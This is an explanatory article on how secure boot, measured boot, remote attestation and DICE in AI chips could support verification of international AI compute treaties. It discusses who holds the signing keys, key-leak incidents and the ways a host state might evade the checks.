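# Secure boot and measured boot in hardware for verifying AI treaties

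## What are secure boot and measured boot, and why would a treaty use them?

Secure boot and measured boot are two ways of handling the code that a computer chip runs when it starts up. Secure boot stops the chip from running code that lacks an approved signature. Measured boot lets the code run and records which code it was. Both are common in ordinary computers. In the last few years, AI governance researchers have proposed building them into AI chips so that rival states can check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI.

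Suppose two such states agree that neither will train an AI model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have drafted roughly this kind of agreement, in which a coalition led by the United States and China restricts the scale of AI training. Verification is a key part of their draft because the parties do not trust each other. Now suppose one of the two states has a data centre with 20,000 AI chips. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the data centre performs about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations in a year. That could be one forbidden training run or a dozen permitted ones, and the two look much alike from outside. Electricity readings show that the chips are busy, but as Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, they cannot on their own distinguish AI training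 from climate simulation or other heavy computing. Existing rules with compute thresholds, such as the EU's AI Act, avoid this problem by relying on figures that developers report themselves.

The chips can measure computation more directly than the electricity meter can. Every operation passes through them, so a program on each chip could count operations, log which model they were used for, and send inspectors a signed total. But if the state that runs the data centre can replace that program with one that counts only every second operation, inspectors can't trust the signed total.

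### What happens when a chip starts

The counting program would be part of the chip's firmware, or would depend on it. Firmware is the low-level code that starts a chip and controls its basic functions. Most of it is stored in rewritable memory so that companies can fix bugs after the chip ships, but anyone who can write to that memory can try to change the firmware. The start-up process therefore has to begin with code the owner cannot rewrite. This code is the boot ROM, which is fixed at manufacture and runs first. The boot ROM is normally part of the chip's root of trust, the part that must work correctly for any later check to be reliable. Nothing else on the chip checks the root of trust, so a flaw in the boot ROM, whether accidental or deliberate, can last as long as the chip does.

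Secure boot and measured boot both use hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces 256 bits whatever the file's size. Changing a single character gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same one. A digital signature is a value computed from a file using a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that file. Secure boot mainly uses signatures to check who approved a piece of firmware, while measured boot mainly uses hashes to record which firmware the machine loaded.

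Secure boot is a start-up process that runs only code with a valid signature from an authorized key. The boot ROM checks the next piece of firmware, and the checks continue from there through later pieces. If a signature is missing or wrong, the chip usually halts. *TPMSpy* (Lacko and Švenda, 2026), a study of how real operating systems carry out measured boot, describes this as verification in advance, in which the machine decides on its own, before the code runs, whether to allow it.

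Measured boot is a start-up process that records a hash, called a measurement, of each piece of code before running it. The chip can later send its measurements to an outside party in a signed report called an attestation. That party compares them with reference values, which are the hashes it expects from builds it has accepted. Measured boot doesn't block any code by itself, and Lacko and Švenda stress that malicious firmware can still take control of the machine. If the implementation is sound, though, the malicious firmware cannot erase the hash that earlier code recorded before handing over control.

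If engineers at the data centre load firmware that makes the counter skip every second operation, secure boot stops the chip from starting because the signature check fails. With measured boot, the chip starts and trains the model, but the inspectors find an unfamiliar hash in its next report. If the company holding the firmware signing key wrote and signed the altered version, secure boot lets it run. Measured boot still exposes the change, provided that the measuring code measures the firmware correctly and the key that signs the report is secure. The same company usually supplies both, so measured boot is not a complete safeguard against that company.

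### Loose names

Sources use these terms inconsistently. Lacko and Švenda treat "verified boot" and "secure boot" as synonyms, and likewise "measured boot" and "trusted boot". But Microsoft uses "Trusted Boot" for a Windows feature that builds on signature checks and borrows elements of measurement. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) lists secure boot, measured boot and remote attestation as three separate techniques.

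Writers on treaties draw the line between secure boot and measured boot differently from computer-security specialists. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is a long survey of verification methods by researchers at RAND and elsewhere. It defines secure boot in the usual way, as a guarantee that a chip will run only approved system software, but adds a protected private key so that the software can sign messages. A footnote also counts remote attestation of firmware as part of secure boot. The survey's "secure boot" therefore includes much of what a specialist would call measured boot, and a reader who takes it to mean only a signature check will miss much of the proposal. In the usual sense of the terms, secure boot blocks unapproved software, measured boot records what software was loaded, and attestation sends that record to someone else.

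### Three parties and no neutral signer

The owner of an office laptop wants its boot checks to work. The attacker is an outsider, and the owner trusts the vendor, the company that designs the chip and normally signs its firmware. But phone makers use secure boot against owners who want to install their own software, and cloud customers use related hardware features to keep their data from the company that runs the servers. Even in those cases, security still depends on the vendor.

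Under a treaty, the host state is the party on whose territory the monitored chips run. It has authority over the building, the staff and the power supply, and it can open hardware in private, using a government's budget. The host may try to cheat, but it also has reasonable fears. A monitoring device could leak its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or contain a hidden switch that lets a rival turn its chips off.

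The verifier is the state or body that checks whether the host state complies. In nuclear arms control, as Baker and colleagues note, the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other directly, while the International Atomic Energy Agency verifies multilateral agreements. A verifier wants evidence that the host cannot fake. It may also be tempted to collect more than the treaty allows, so the host has to be able to inspect the verifier's tools.

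The vendor wants to sell fast chips on schedule. One hardware security expert told Baker and colleagues that it is very hard to persuade hardware companies to give up performance for security. More importantly, a vendor must obey a government's laws, and for the most advanced AI chips that government is likely to be a party to the treaty.

A valid signature from a chip's vendor can leave one side of a treaty unconvinced. If an American chip is in a Chinese data centre, American inspectors might trust the American vendor's signature, but the Chinese government has to wonder what else the US government could get that vendor to sign. If the chip is Chinese-designed, the vendor and the data centre are both under the Chinese government, so the signature gives American inspectors very little assurance. Chinese inspectors have the same problem with American chips in an American data centre.

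Computer security research has mostly not dealt with the situation Baker and colleagues describe, in which chip designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and users may all collude against a separate verifier because a government coordinates them. Several of the security experts they interviewed said this differs from the threats they usually plan for. The verifier can't rely on the usual assumption that at least one of those companies is trustworthy.

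A neutral body could hold the signing key. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) consider a trusted third party for inspection and enforcement, but judge that it would be extremely difficult to find or create one that all major powers would accept. They propose using hardware instead. They seem right about the difficulty, but the hardware runs firmware that somebody still has to approve.

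### Two proposals that rely on boot security

Baker and colleagues set out six largely independent layers of verification for projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. Three use technology, namely features built into the chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors for things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence work. Boot security matters most for the on-chip layer, which uses the AI chips themselves to help verify compliance. Secure boot is the only hardware feature this layer strictly needs, and it must at least be tamper-evident, meaning that tampering leaves traces an inspector can find.

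In the on-chip layer, an operator loading a job would declare whether it is training or ordinary use of a model, and where in memory the model weights and data will be. System software on the chip would compare the declaration with the code and data that actually pass through. It would then sign either a certificate recording how the resulting model or output was produced, or a log for the verifier to test later. Secure boot is meant to ensure that the chip runs this software and not a substitute. An operator might still throw away an inconvenient certificate, so the chip could keep a protected count of how many it has issued. Alternatively, inspectors could add up the chip-hours on all the certificates and compare the total with what the known chips must have done in that time.

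Baker and colleagues acknowledge that checking a declaration against deliberately disguised code is an unsolved problem. They doubt that the security features of current and next-generation AI chips would withstand attacks by a determined state, and hardware flaws usually cannot be fixed after manufacture. Replacing four million of NVIDIA's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They also note that the vendor typically approves the firmware, though it may be feasible to transfer that authority to a chosen verifier.

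The other proposal puts the monitoring in a separate device. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a guarantee processor, a small auditable processor that monitors an AI chip and certifies or enforces rules on its use. A secure enclosure protects the hardware from physical interference. A tamper-evident enclosure is enough for reporting on past use, but binding promises about future use require a tamper-responsive one, which disables the hardware when someone opens it.

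Their design can handle the limit in the opening example. In their most detailed version, all data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through a buffer that the guarantee processor can read. Each guarantee processor keeps a log of how many operations each device has performed. When its chip sends data to another chip, the log is sent too, and the receiving processor updates its own copy. At the end, the system can certify a total for the whole cluster without counting any work twice or revealing the model.

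The guarantee processor has firmware too, and Petrie and Aarne want it to have secure boot and protection against reloading older versions. The boot problem therefore remains, but their proposal moves it from a huge proprietary chip to a much smaller one whose design both states could read. Their proposal also allows for updates that need approval from several parties instead of one company. I think the smaller size is the more certain gain, since sharing the approval only helps if the processor enforces it.

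### Where things stand in late 2026

No AI treaty uses secure boot or measured boot. There are only proposals and some commercial features that resemble parts of them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds on-chip verification in four. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms for feasibility and found that the ones most needed for treaty verification, such as counting operations on the chip, are also the least mature.

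Commercial work is further along, because companies want to protect their models from theft. NVIDIA, Huawei, Google and other firms have built or announced versions of Confidential Computing, a hardware feature that includes secure boot and lets parties share encrypted data with only one agreed program. The UK AI Security Institute has used some of these products in a pilot of confidential safety tests with the AI developer Anthropic. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for both methods, with AI chips verifying their boot integrity in hardware and storing boot measurements for attestation. All of this work serves buyers who trust the vendor's claims about its own chips.

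China and the United States, the two states that matter most, are talking about AI, though about much looser arrangements than a treaty. After a summit in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, Associated Press). At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, President Trump said that the risks of AI need careful management but that Washington would resist measures that stifle its development (IANS, 2026, *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*). President Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, 2026, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*). The two leaders agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI, but as of 28 November neither side had explained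 how that would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

Researchers from the US and China are working together on the technical side of verification. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) write in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and that workable arrangements will need more research, testing and contact with public authorities.

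New hardware would be slow to arrive even if the politics changed. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in guarantee hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development after a manufacturer starts work on them. Updating the firmware on chips already in data centres would be much quicker, but if those chips have secure boot, the vendor has to sign the new firmware.

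## How does secure boot decide what a chip may run?

A chip with secure boot checks its firmware every time it starts, using a number that the vendor fixed inside the chip at the factory. The Open Compute Project's *Hardware Secure Boot*, a specification for data-centre hardware by engineers from Microsoft, Google, Intel and other companies, describes a typical design.

At the factory, the vendor creates a pair of keys, keeps the secret one, and burns a hash of the public one into the chip's fuses. A fuse is a microscopic element that stores one bit, and burning it is permanent. The hash takes less room than the key. The specification calls for a hash of at least 384 bits, while an RSA public key (a common type) of the strength it recommends has at least 3,072.

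When the chip gets power, the boot ROM copies the firmware, its signature and the full public key from rewritable memory into memory inside the chip that no outside device can reach. Otherwise, an attacker could swap the firmware after it passes the check and before it runs. The ROM then hashes the public key and compares the result with the hash stored in the fuses. If they match, it hashes the firmware and uses the public key to check the signature against that hash. The firmware runs only if both checks succeed.

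If engineers at the data centre alter the operation counter in the firmware, the vendor's signature no longer matches. They could create their own key pair and sign the altered firmware with it, and that signature would be mathematically valid. But the ROM would reject their public key because its hash doesn't match the one stored in the chip's fuses.

The ROM usually checks only the first piece of changeable code. That code checks the next piece in the same way, and so on through the later stages. If a check fails, the chip can try a recovery copy, which also needs a valid signature.

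Vendors fix bugs often, and signing every fix with the root key, whose hash is in the fuses, would expose that key to theft. The specification therefore recommends a key manifest, a signed list of working keys. The root key signs only this list, and the working keys sign the firmware, so the vendor can keep the root key offline most of the time.

### Rollback protection and revocation

A signature stays valid even after the vendor finds a flaw in the firmware. If version 7 has a bug that lets someone switch off the counter, the vendor can publish a corrected version 8, but the data centre could reinstall version 7. Rollback protection prevents this. The vendor puts a version number inside the signed data, and the chip stores a minimum version number that can only go up, often because it is stored in fuses. Once version 8 has raised the minimum to 8, the chip will not run version 7.

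The complete test is short. Given firmware F with version number v, a public key K and a signature S, the ROM runs F only if

- the hash of K equals the hash in the fuses,
- S is a valid signature on F and v under the key K, and
- v is at least as high as the chip's version counter.

Revocation withdraws approval from a key or from particular firmware. Revoking a key on a chip usually means burning another fuse, and the Open Compute Project notes that one byte of fuses can revoke eight keys. Its rules require the revocation instruction to come in a signed image, so that a hacker cannot revoke the vendor's key and install a new one. The party that signs firmware therefore also controls revocation. But a revocation takes effect on a chip only when someone loads the image that carries it. Under a treaty, that person works for the host state, which can decline the update if it prefers the flawed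 version 7.

The root key is the hardest thing to replace, because a chip can move to a new one only if its designers left room for a spare. *How secure boot and trusted boot can be owner-controlled*, an essay critical of fused keys, points out that many designs allow the vendor to set the key only once or a few times, so the only remedy for a serious leak may be to replace every device. OpenTitan, an open-source design for security chips, has several root keys in its ROM. But according to OpenTitan's *Secure Boot*, the factory can disable a leaked key only in chips it makes after discovering the leak, so older chips still accept it.

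Some of this rigidity is deliberate, because if software could easily replace the root key, so could an attacker who took over the software. But when a key leaks, the chips' owner bears the cost, which could be large. Baker and colleagues put the cost of replacing four million H100s at $120 billion.

### Who holds the keys

On ordinary PCs and servers, several companies share control. Most of these machines have firmware that follows the UEFI standard, whose Secure Boot feature uses four stores of keys and hashes. The US National Security Agency's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025) explains how they work together. An allow list (DB) identifies acceptable start-up programs, and a deny list (DBX) identifies revoked ones. The deny list takes priority, and a program that matches neither list doesn't run. Anyone with a key exchange key (KEK) can change both lists, and the holder of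 the machine's single platform key (PK) decides who has a key exchange key.

The platform key usually belongs to the machine's manufacturer, but Microsoft has the widest influence. Microsoft (2025) explains that Windows machines have all carried the same Microsoft certificates since Secure Boot arrived, and that Microsoft issues the updates to the deny list. Many versions of Linux also depend on Microsoft, because they start through shim, a small program that Microsoft signs.

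Owners can install their own keys, which is useful for a company that wants tighter control of its laptops. Under a treaty, though, the owner is the host state or a company that answers to it, and a verifier can't rely on an allow list that the host can rewrite.

Many Intel machines have another check, called Boot Guard, beneath UEFI. It verifies the UEFI firmware itself using a key whose hash is stored in the fuses, so the owner cannot change the key. Intel says the machine's manufacturer generates this key, according to ServeTheHome's *Intel Boot Guard OEM private key allegedly leaked* (2023).

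In OpenTitan, the "silicon creator", the organisation that set up the chip at manufacture, signs the first changeable stage of the start-up code, and the "silicon owner" signs everything above it. If ownership passes to someone else, the new owner has to trust the creator but none of the previous owners. A treaty could use this arrangement to let a host control its own software while another party controlled the monitoring code underneath. But the creator's role lasts for the life of the chip, and the creator signs the lower stage alone. The Open Compute Project's specification allows for chips that require both a manufacturer's and a customer's signature on the same image, which is closer to what rival states would want.

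NVIDIA's arrangement matters most for proposals that use the AI chip itself, but NVIDIA has published little about it. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) pieced together how an H100 starts up from NVIDIA's patents, the open parts of its driver, their own experiments and a forum post by an NVIDIA engineer. On boards with a separate Microchip controller, the controller starts first. It checks the firmware of the H100's Foundation Security Processor, and that processor's boot ROM checks the same firmware. The Foundation Security Processor then checks the first code for the GPU System Processor, which manages the chip. That code checks the main management firmware before starting it. The Secure Processor, which handles much of the protection for confidential workloads, starts last.

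NVIDIA signs the firmware. The management firmware usually comes bundled with the driver, so the host computer loads it onto the chip at start-up, and the signature check prevents a substitution. Gu and colleagues could not see how the GPU System Processor starts the Secure Processor, because this happens inside the chip. The driver code suggests that the order can differ from the next generation, Blackwell, onward. A foreign government would therefore be relying on a boot sequence that independent specialists could only partly reconstruct.

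In *ASCEND-CC*, Huawei researchers (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) modified the firmware of the Huawei Ascend 910A, an AI chip for data centres, to protect models and data from the company running the servers. Their design depends on the vendor in a similar way. The vendor embeds a key in the chip's fuses, and at start-up the control processor checks that the manufacturer's root key signed the firmware. The researchers call this "measured boot", and the design does use a measurement of the firmware when it creates encryption keys, but rejecting unsigned firmware is usually called secure boot. A rival state is in the same position with the American and Chinese chips, because one company in the chip's home country decides what the chip accepts.

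### What the holder of the signing key can do

Whoever holds the signing key can approve any firmware, because one valid signature is enough. The holder can also withhold approval. If the US and China agreed on a counting program for the H100's firmware, nobody could load it until NVIDIA signed it, and the US government could order NVIDIA not to. The holder can retire old firmware too, by signing an update that raises the version counter. A chip that loads the update can never run the older version again, even if both states had inspected and accepted that version.

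A signer can also approve firmware for selected chips only, which is a standard feature of OpenTitan's design. The signer chooses hardware details, such as all or part of the chip's identity number, and the ROM includes them when it computes the hash, so the signature is valid only on chips with matching details. A vendor might use this to make a test image for a chip that a customer has returned. But a vendor could also prepare a special image for 500 of the 20,000 chips in a data centre. Inspectors who tested only the other chips would find nothing wrong, and if they obtained the special image, it would not start on their own test chip.

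None of the ROM's three conditions concerns what the firmware does. The UEFI Forum's *Secure Boot and Driver Signing*, part of the standard, describes signing as a way to confirm where a program came from and that nobody has changed it. The signer may have examined the program first, and the NSA notes that Microsoft requires start-up programs to pass tests of quality, safety and compatibility. But the machine cannot check whether a signed program was tested. Testing can also miss flaws. In *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (2025), Matrosov and Pagani, of the firmware security company Binarly, describe a Microsoft-signed program with a flaw that lets attackers bypass Secure Boot on any machine that trusts the certificate behind it.

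A signature also doesn't show how many other versions the vendor has signed. The vendor computes signatures on its own equipment, which leaves no trace on the chips. It could sign two different images, label both version 8, publish one and secretly give the other to a friendly data centre. Any chip with that vendor's key in its fuses would run either image.

### Leaked and misused keys

Anyone who steals the vendor's signing key can also approve firmware, because a chip cannot distinguish the thief's signatures from the vendor's. This has happened repeatedly in the PC industry. Most of the figures below come from Matrosov and Pagani, and those for PKfail come from Binarly's *PKfail* (2024).

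| Incident | Keys involved | Known reach |
|---|---|---|
| LC/FC, a Lenovo-related leak (2022) | 5 Boot Guard keys and 1 key for sensor firmware | 47 Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel products |
| MSI, a PC maker (2023) | 4 Boot Guard keys | 116 devices |
| MSI (2023) | 27 keys for signing firmware images | 57 products |
| PKfail (2024) | 22 test keys in use as platform keys | almost 850 devices |
| Clevo, a laptop maker (2025) | 2 Boot Guard keys | 15 Gigabyte firmware images |

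The MSI keys became public after a ransomware gang broke into the company and released 1.5 terabytes of its data. The number of affected devices is uncertain, since Binarly's *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023) had put the number of products affected by the leaked Boot Guard keys at 166. Binarly also found Intel and Supermicro machines sharing one of the keys from the 2022 leak. Its researchers suspected that Intel was generating keys for manufacturers, which is hard to reconcile with Intel's statement that manufacturers generate their own. If specialists cannot tell who created a key, a treaty verifier would struggle to identify everyone who has ever had a copy.

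PKfail resulted from poor key management. American Megatrends International, which supplies firmware to many PC makers, included test platform keys in its sample code and expected its customers to replace them. Many didn't, although the certificates were marked "DO NOT TRUST". More than 10% of the firmware images in Binarly's collection used an untrusted platform key. Someone had also posted one of the secret keys on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, in a file protected by a four-character password. The problem had been public knowledge since 2016.

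Binarly then let anyone upload firmware for checking. Pagani (2024), in *PKfail Two Months Later*, reported untrusted keys in 791 of 10,095 images, or about 8%, including firmware for cash machines and voting machines. People chose what to upload, so the sample isn't representative, but the rate is close to the earlier result.

Bad UEFI platform keys can be replaced because they sit in rewritable memory, and CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, points owners to a tool that does this. By May 2025 Matrosov and Pagani had found no new devices with the PKfail problem. But they were still finding firmware that relied on the Boot Guard keys from the 2022 and 2023 leaks, because the hashes of those keys are stored in fuses, which cannot be rewritten.

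An attacker doesn't always need to steal a key. Matrosov and Pagani also report that Google's security team found that AMD processors, including server models, protected their microcode (the lowest-level instructions in a processor) with an example key printed in a public US standards document. Google could therefore forge updates that the processors accepted.

These cases don't show how often keys for AI chips would leak. PC firmware passes through many companies, whereas NVIDIA designs its own chips and signs their firmware, so its keys probably have fewer places to leak from. But much more depends on each key. Matrosov and Pagani describe this trade-off among PC makers. Lenovo used 154 platform keys over four years, while Acer used six. A small set is easier to guard, but losing one key affects far more machines. The root key for an AI chip under a treaty would also attract national intelligence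 services, which are more capable than a ransomware gang and less likely to publish what they steal.

### Old signatures that still work

UEFI's certificates expire, but programs already signed with them can still run. Microsoft's original certificates, from 2011, expired on 24 June, 27 June and 19 October 2026. In guidance published in December 2025, the NSA urged organisations to check that their machines had the 2023 replacements, and noted that older machines might also need to keep a 2011 certificate. According to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026), a machine that missed the change still starts normally but can no longer receive new revocations or fixes for its start-up code. It therefore cannot block old signed programs that are later found to be dangerous.

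Revocation blocks old programs only if someone remembers to revoke them. In July 2026, the security company ESET reported in *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot* (2026) that 11 old versions of shim with Microsoft signatures had flaws up to a decade old. The certificate behind them had expired, but most machines would still run them because nobody had revoked them, as SC Media's *Old Microsoft-signed UEFI applications can bypass Secure Boot* (2026) explains. An attacker can put one of these old shims on a machine, where it passes the signature check, and then use its flaw to run any other program. TechSpot's *Microsoft finally patched Secure Boot bypasses that were hiding in plain sight* (2026) dates the weakness back to 2013.

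A machine can run out of room to store revocations. BlackLotus, malware that takes over a Windows machine as it starts, exploited a flaw found in so many signed programs that their hashes would not fit in the deny list on many devices. An earlier flaw in a widely used Linux start-up program caused the same problem on some older machines. AI chips that record revocations in fuses also have a limited number of fuses, so their designers have to decide in advance how many revocations to allow for.

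The Hacker News' *BlackX UEFI Bootkit Bypasses Secure Boot on Patched Windows Systems Missing Revocations* (2026) reports that attackers on diplomatic networks in Central Asia bypassed secure boot using signed programs that had not been revoked on the targeted machines. The attackers first had to gain administrator access, which a host state already has in its own data centre. The state can also choose which updates to install.

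A verifier abroad could at least object to an outdated version if it knew which version was running, but UEFI Secure Boot doesn't provide that information. As the NSA points out, Secure Boot enforces its rules inside the machine and has no mechanism of its own for proving its state to an outside party.

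## How does measured boot show what a chip ran?

Measured boot gives a verifier abroad evidence of what a chip ran, which secure boot does not provide. Each stage of the start-up code adds the next stage's hash to a register, a small piece of protected memory, before running that stage. The hardware later signs the register's contents, and the host sends the signed contents to the verifier.

By then, the firmware under suspicion is already running, so the register has to accept new hashes without letting any program remove old ones.

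On PCs and servers, these registers usually sit in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that works separately from the main software. A TPM has between 8 and 24 of them, according to *RFC 9683* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay), a guide to checking network equipment remotely. The same method works with equivalent registers in other hardware.

### The extend operation

No program can write a value of its choice into a register. It can only extend the register, which means sending a measurement for the hardware to mix in:

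new register = H(old register || measurement)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and || joins two values end to end. After start-up, the register holds one hash that depends on every measurement and their order.

A toy version with small numbers shows the arithmetic, though it is not secure. It replaces the hash function with this rule:

new = (10 × old + m) mod 97

Here m is the measurement, and "mod 97" means the remainder after dividing by 97. The register starts at 0. Suppose the measurements are 12 for the boot loader, 45 for the chip's management firmware and 7 for the operation-counting program. In the last column of the table, someone has altered the management firmware, so its measurement is 46.

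| Code measured | Register with accepted firmware | Register with altered firmware |
|---|---|---|
| Boot loader | (0 + 12) mod 97 = 12 | (0 + 12) mod 97 = 12 |
| Management firmware | (120 + 45) mod 97 = 68 | (120 + 46) mod 97 = 69 |
| Counting program | (680 + 7) mod 97 = 8 | (690 + 7) mod 97 = 18 |

The register ends at 18 instead of 8. Order matters too, since measuring 45 before 12 would give a final value of 68.

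The altered management firmware runs before the counting program and measures it. It can't set the register back to 68, because extending is the only way to change the value. But in the toy version, it can send a false measurement. If it sends 94 instead of 7, the register becomes (690 + 94) mod 97, which is 8, the value the verifier expects. The toy rule is insecure because anyone can find 94 with a line of algebra. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical method better than guessing, which would take around 2²⁵⁶ guesses.

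Restarting the machine clears the registers, but then the trusted start-up code runs first and begins measuring again. Fedorkow and colleagues therefore require that nobody can reset the registers without rerunning that code. Some hardware has failed to meet this requirement, and Lacko and Švenda cite earlier attacks in which researchers reset a separate TPM chip while the computer kept running, then fed it false measurements that hid the attack. A host state could try this in its own building. It would be harder if the registers were inside the AI chip, because the attacker would have to open the chip's casing to reach the connection.

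### One attestation, step by step

Suppose a verifier wants to check one of the 20,000 chips in the data centre from the opening example. The exchange that Fedorkow and colleagues describe would go like this:

1. The verifier's computer generates a fresh random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the machine with a request for the register values.
2. The security hardware signs the register values together with the nonce. The signed package is called a quote, and the signing key never leaves the hardware.
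3. The machine sends back the quote and its event log, a list of the measurements in order, with notes on what each one covers.
4. The verifier's computer checks the signature and confirms that the nonce is the one it sent.
5. It replays the log by starting from the register's initial value and extending it with each listed measurement. The result should equal the signed value.
6. It compares the measurements in the log with its reference values.

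If the chip ran the altered firmware in the toy example, the signed value is 18. An accurate log lists 12, 46 and 7, which replay to 18, and the verifier then finds that 46 isn't among its reference values. If the host changes 46 to 45 in the log, the replay gives 8, which doesn't match the signed value. The log doesn't need its own signature because the verifier can detect edits this way.

The nonce prevents the host from saving a good report and sending it again later. Fedorkow and colleagues advise against trusting the machine if any of these checks fails or the answer takes too long. The signature check also needs a certificate, normally from the vendor, showing that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip.

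The verifier can sometimes skip the log. Early start-up code usually runs once and in a fixed order, so each accepted version produces one known final register value. Operating systems are less predictable. *PRA-TLS* (2026), a design for checking programs on remote machines, points out that Linux may load some components in a different order each time, so two machines with the same software can end up with different values. A treaty that measured only the chip's firmware would probably be simpler to verify, because the verifier could compare one value for each chip.

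The measurements should cover settings as well as code, because the accepted firmware could have a test mode that switches off the counter, and its hash would be the same whether or not that mode was on. Fedorkow and colleagues therefore also measure security-related configuration and stored keys. On PCs, the measurements of code and settings usually go into separate registers, so a change to one doesn't affect the record of the other.

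### Who does what

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, has a common vocabulary for these exchanges. Its *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines seven roles. The last column shows who might fill them under a treaty.

| Role | Job | Under a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the evidence | The monitored chip |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence | The inspectors' computers |
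| Relying Party | Acts on the result | The body that judges compliance |
| Endorser | Vouches for the Attester's ability to measure and sign | Normally the vendor |
| Reference Value Provider | Supplies the expected measurements | The vendor, or others who build the firmware |
| Verifier Owner | Sets the rules for checking evidence | The inspecting state or body |
| Relying Party Owner | Sets the rules for acting on results | The treaty parties |

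One organisation can have several roles. Fedorkow and colleagues expect the manufacturer to be both Endorser and Reference Value Provider in most cases, but they leave that choice to the Verifier Owner. This differs from secure boot, where the vendor's key is in the chip's fuses and binds every user of the chip. With measured boot, each state can keep its own list of accepted hashes on its own computers and change it without touching the chips, though it still has to decide where those hashes should come from.

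The inspectors' computers need protection too, because they read data that the host may have designed to exploit a bug. Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues (*TrustMee*, 2026) note that each type of hardware has its own format, so checking software usually contains a separate module for each, and a flaw in one module can compromise all the checks. Their system runs each module in an isolated environment and includes the module's hash in the final result. A treaty that covered both American and Chinese chips would have a similar problem with differing formats. Isolation would limit the damage from a faulty module, but the verifier would still have to trust each module to interpret its kind of chip correctly.

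### DICE puts the measurement into a key

Small devices often have no room for a TPM. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that writes the TPM standard, has a lighter alternative called the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE). With DICE, the chip uses a hash of the code to compute the secret from which it makes its keys.

The chip starts with a random secret of its own, installed at manufacture. After each restart, only the DICE hardware or code can read it. The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) gives this formula for the next secret:

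first derived secret = H(device secret || H(first code))

DICE then blocks access to the original secret, erases any copies from memory, passes the derived secret to the first code, and starts it. (The specification also allows HMAC, a keyed hash that protects the original secret better.) Each later stage likewise combines its own secret with a measurement of the next stage, passes on the result, and erases its own secret before handing over control (Embedded Computing Design, *DICE offers enhanced security and unique device identification*).

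If someone alters the counting program, the stage before it computes a different hash and therefore a different secret. The altered program can't compute the secret that the accepted program would have received, because that requires the previous stage's secret, which is no longer available.

Outside parties cannot check a secret directly, so the chip turns its secrets into signing keys. *The Lazarus Effect* (2020), a paper on repairing hacked devices, describes a common arrangement. The first code makes two key pairs and uses one, the device's identity key, to sign a certificate for the other. It then wipes the derived secret and the private identity key, so later software receives only the second key pair and the certificates. In the version that *Scalable Attestation of Virtualized Execution Environments in Hybrid- and Multi-Cloud* (2023) describes, the certificates also contain the measurements.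 The verifier follows the chain of certificates back to the manufacturer and compares the measurements in the last certificate with its reference values.

A security fix changes the keys just as tampering does. If the first code measured at boot changes, the chip gets a new identity key, which the old certificate doesn't cover. Designers can avoid this by keeping that code small and not changing it.

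DICE is also weaker than a TPM in one respect, because the running software holds a signing key that a TPM would keep from it. The Trusted Computing Group warns that if a device leaks the secret belonging to authorised code, someone else may be able to impersonate it. A host state could exploit a bug in accepted firmware once, copy the secret, load altered firmware, and keep signing reports with the old key.

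DICE doesn't measure itself. The specification lets manufacturers either make DICE unchangeable after production or keep the ability to update it. An update doesn't normally change the secret DICE derives, so a vendor could replace the measuring code without later reports showing the change. Rival states would have good reason to insist on the unchangeable version. The attestation standard built on DICE is still changing, and the Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Attestation Architecture* (2026) was out for public comment in July.

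### Proving that secure boot was switched on

A verifier might want proof that a chip's signature checks were working. In *Roots of Trust are difficult* (July 2023), the Linux developer Matthew Garrett argued that signature checking alone cannot provide this proof.

Processors usually leave the factory with signature checks switched off, because each computer maker adds its own signing key later and engineers need to test unsigned code. A processor in that state will run any code. The owner could read the setting through the operating system, but if the checks were off, an attacker may have replaced that system with one that always reports them as on. The reported setting therefore can't show whether the machine enforced the checks.

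A company that designs AI chips and signs their firmware could install its key before the chips leave the factory. But Garrett notes that development units often have no checks, and a host state might obtain some of these units.

The solution, in Garrett's view, is for the root of trust to give signed evidence of what it did. Garrett sets three conditions. The root of trust must

1. measure its secure boot policy before it runs any changeable code,
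2. include the trusted signing key in that measurement, and
3. actually carry out the signature check before it runs any changeable code.

The first condition applies even when the checks are off. If a chip recorded "checks on" when they were on but nothing when they were off, an attacker's firmware could run first with the checks off and add the "checks on" measurement itself. Always recording the true setting first prevents this, because the firmware cannot remove the earlier entry. The second condition is needed to detect a processor that checks signatures correctly but against the attacker's key. Without the third, the chip would have recorded a policy that it didn't follow.

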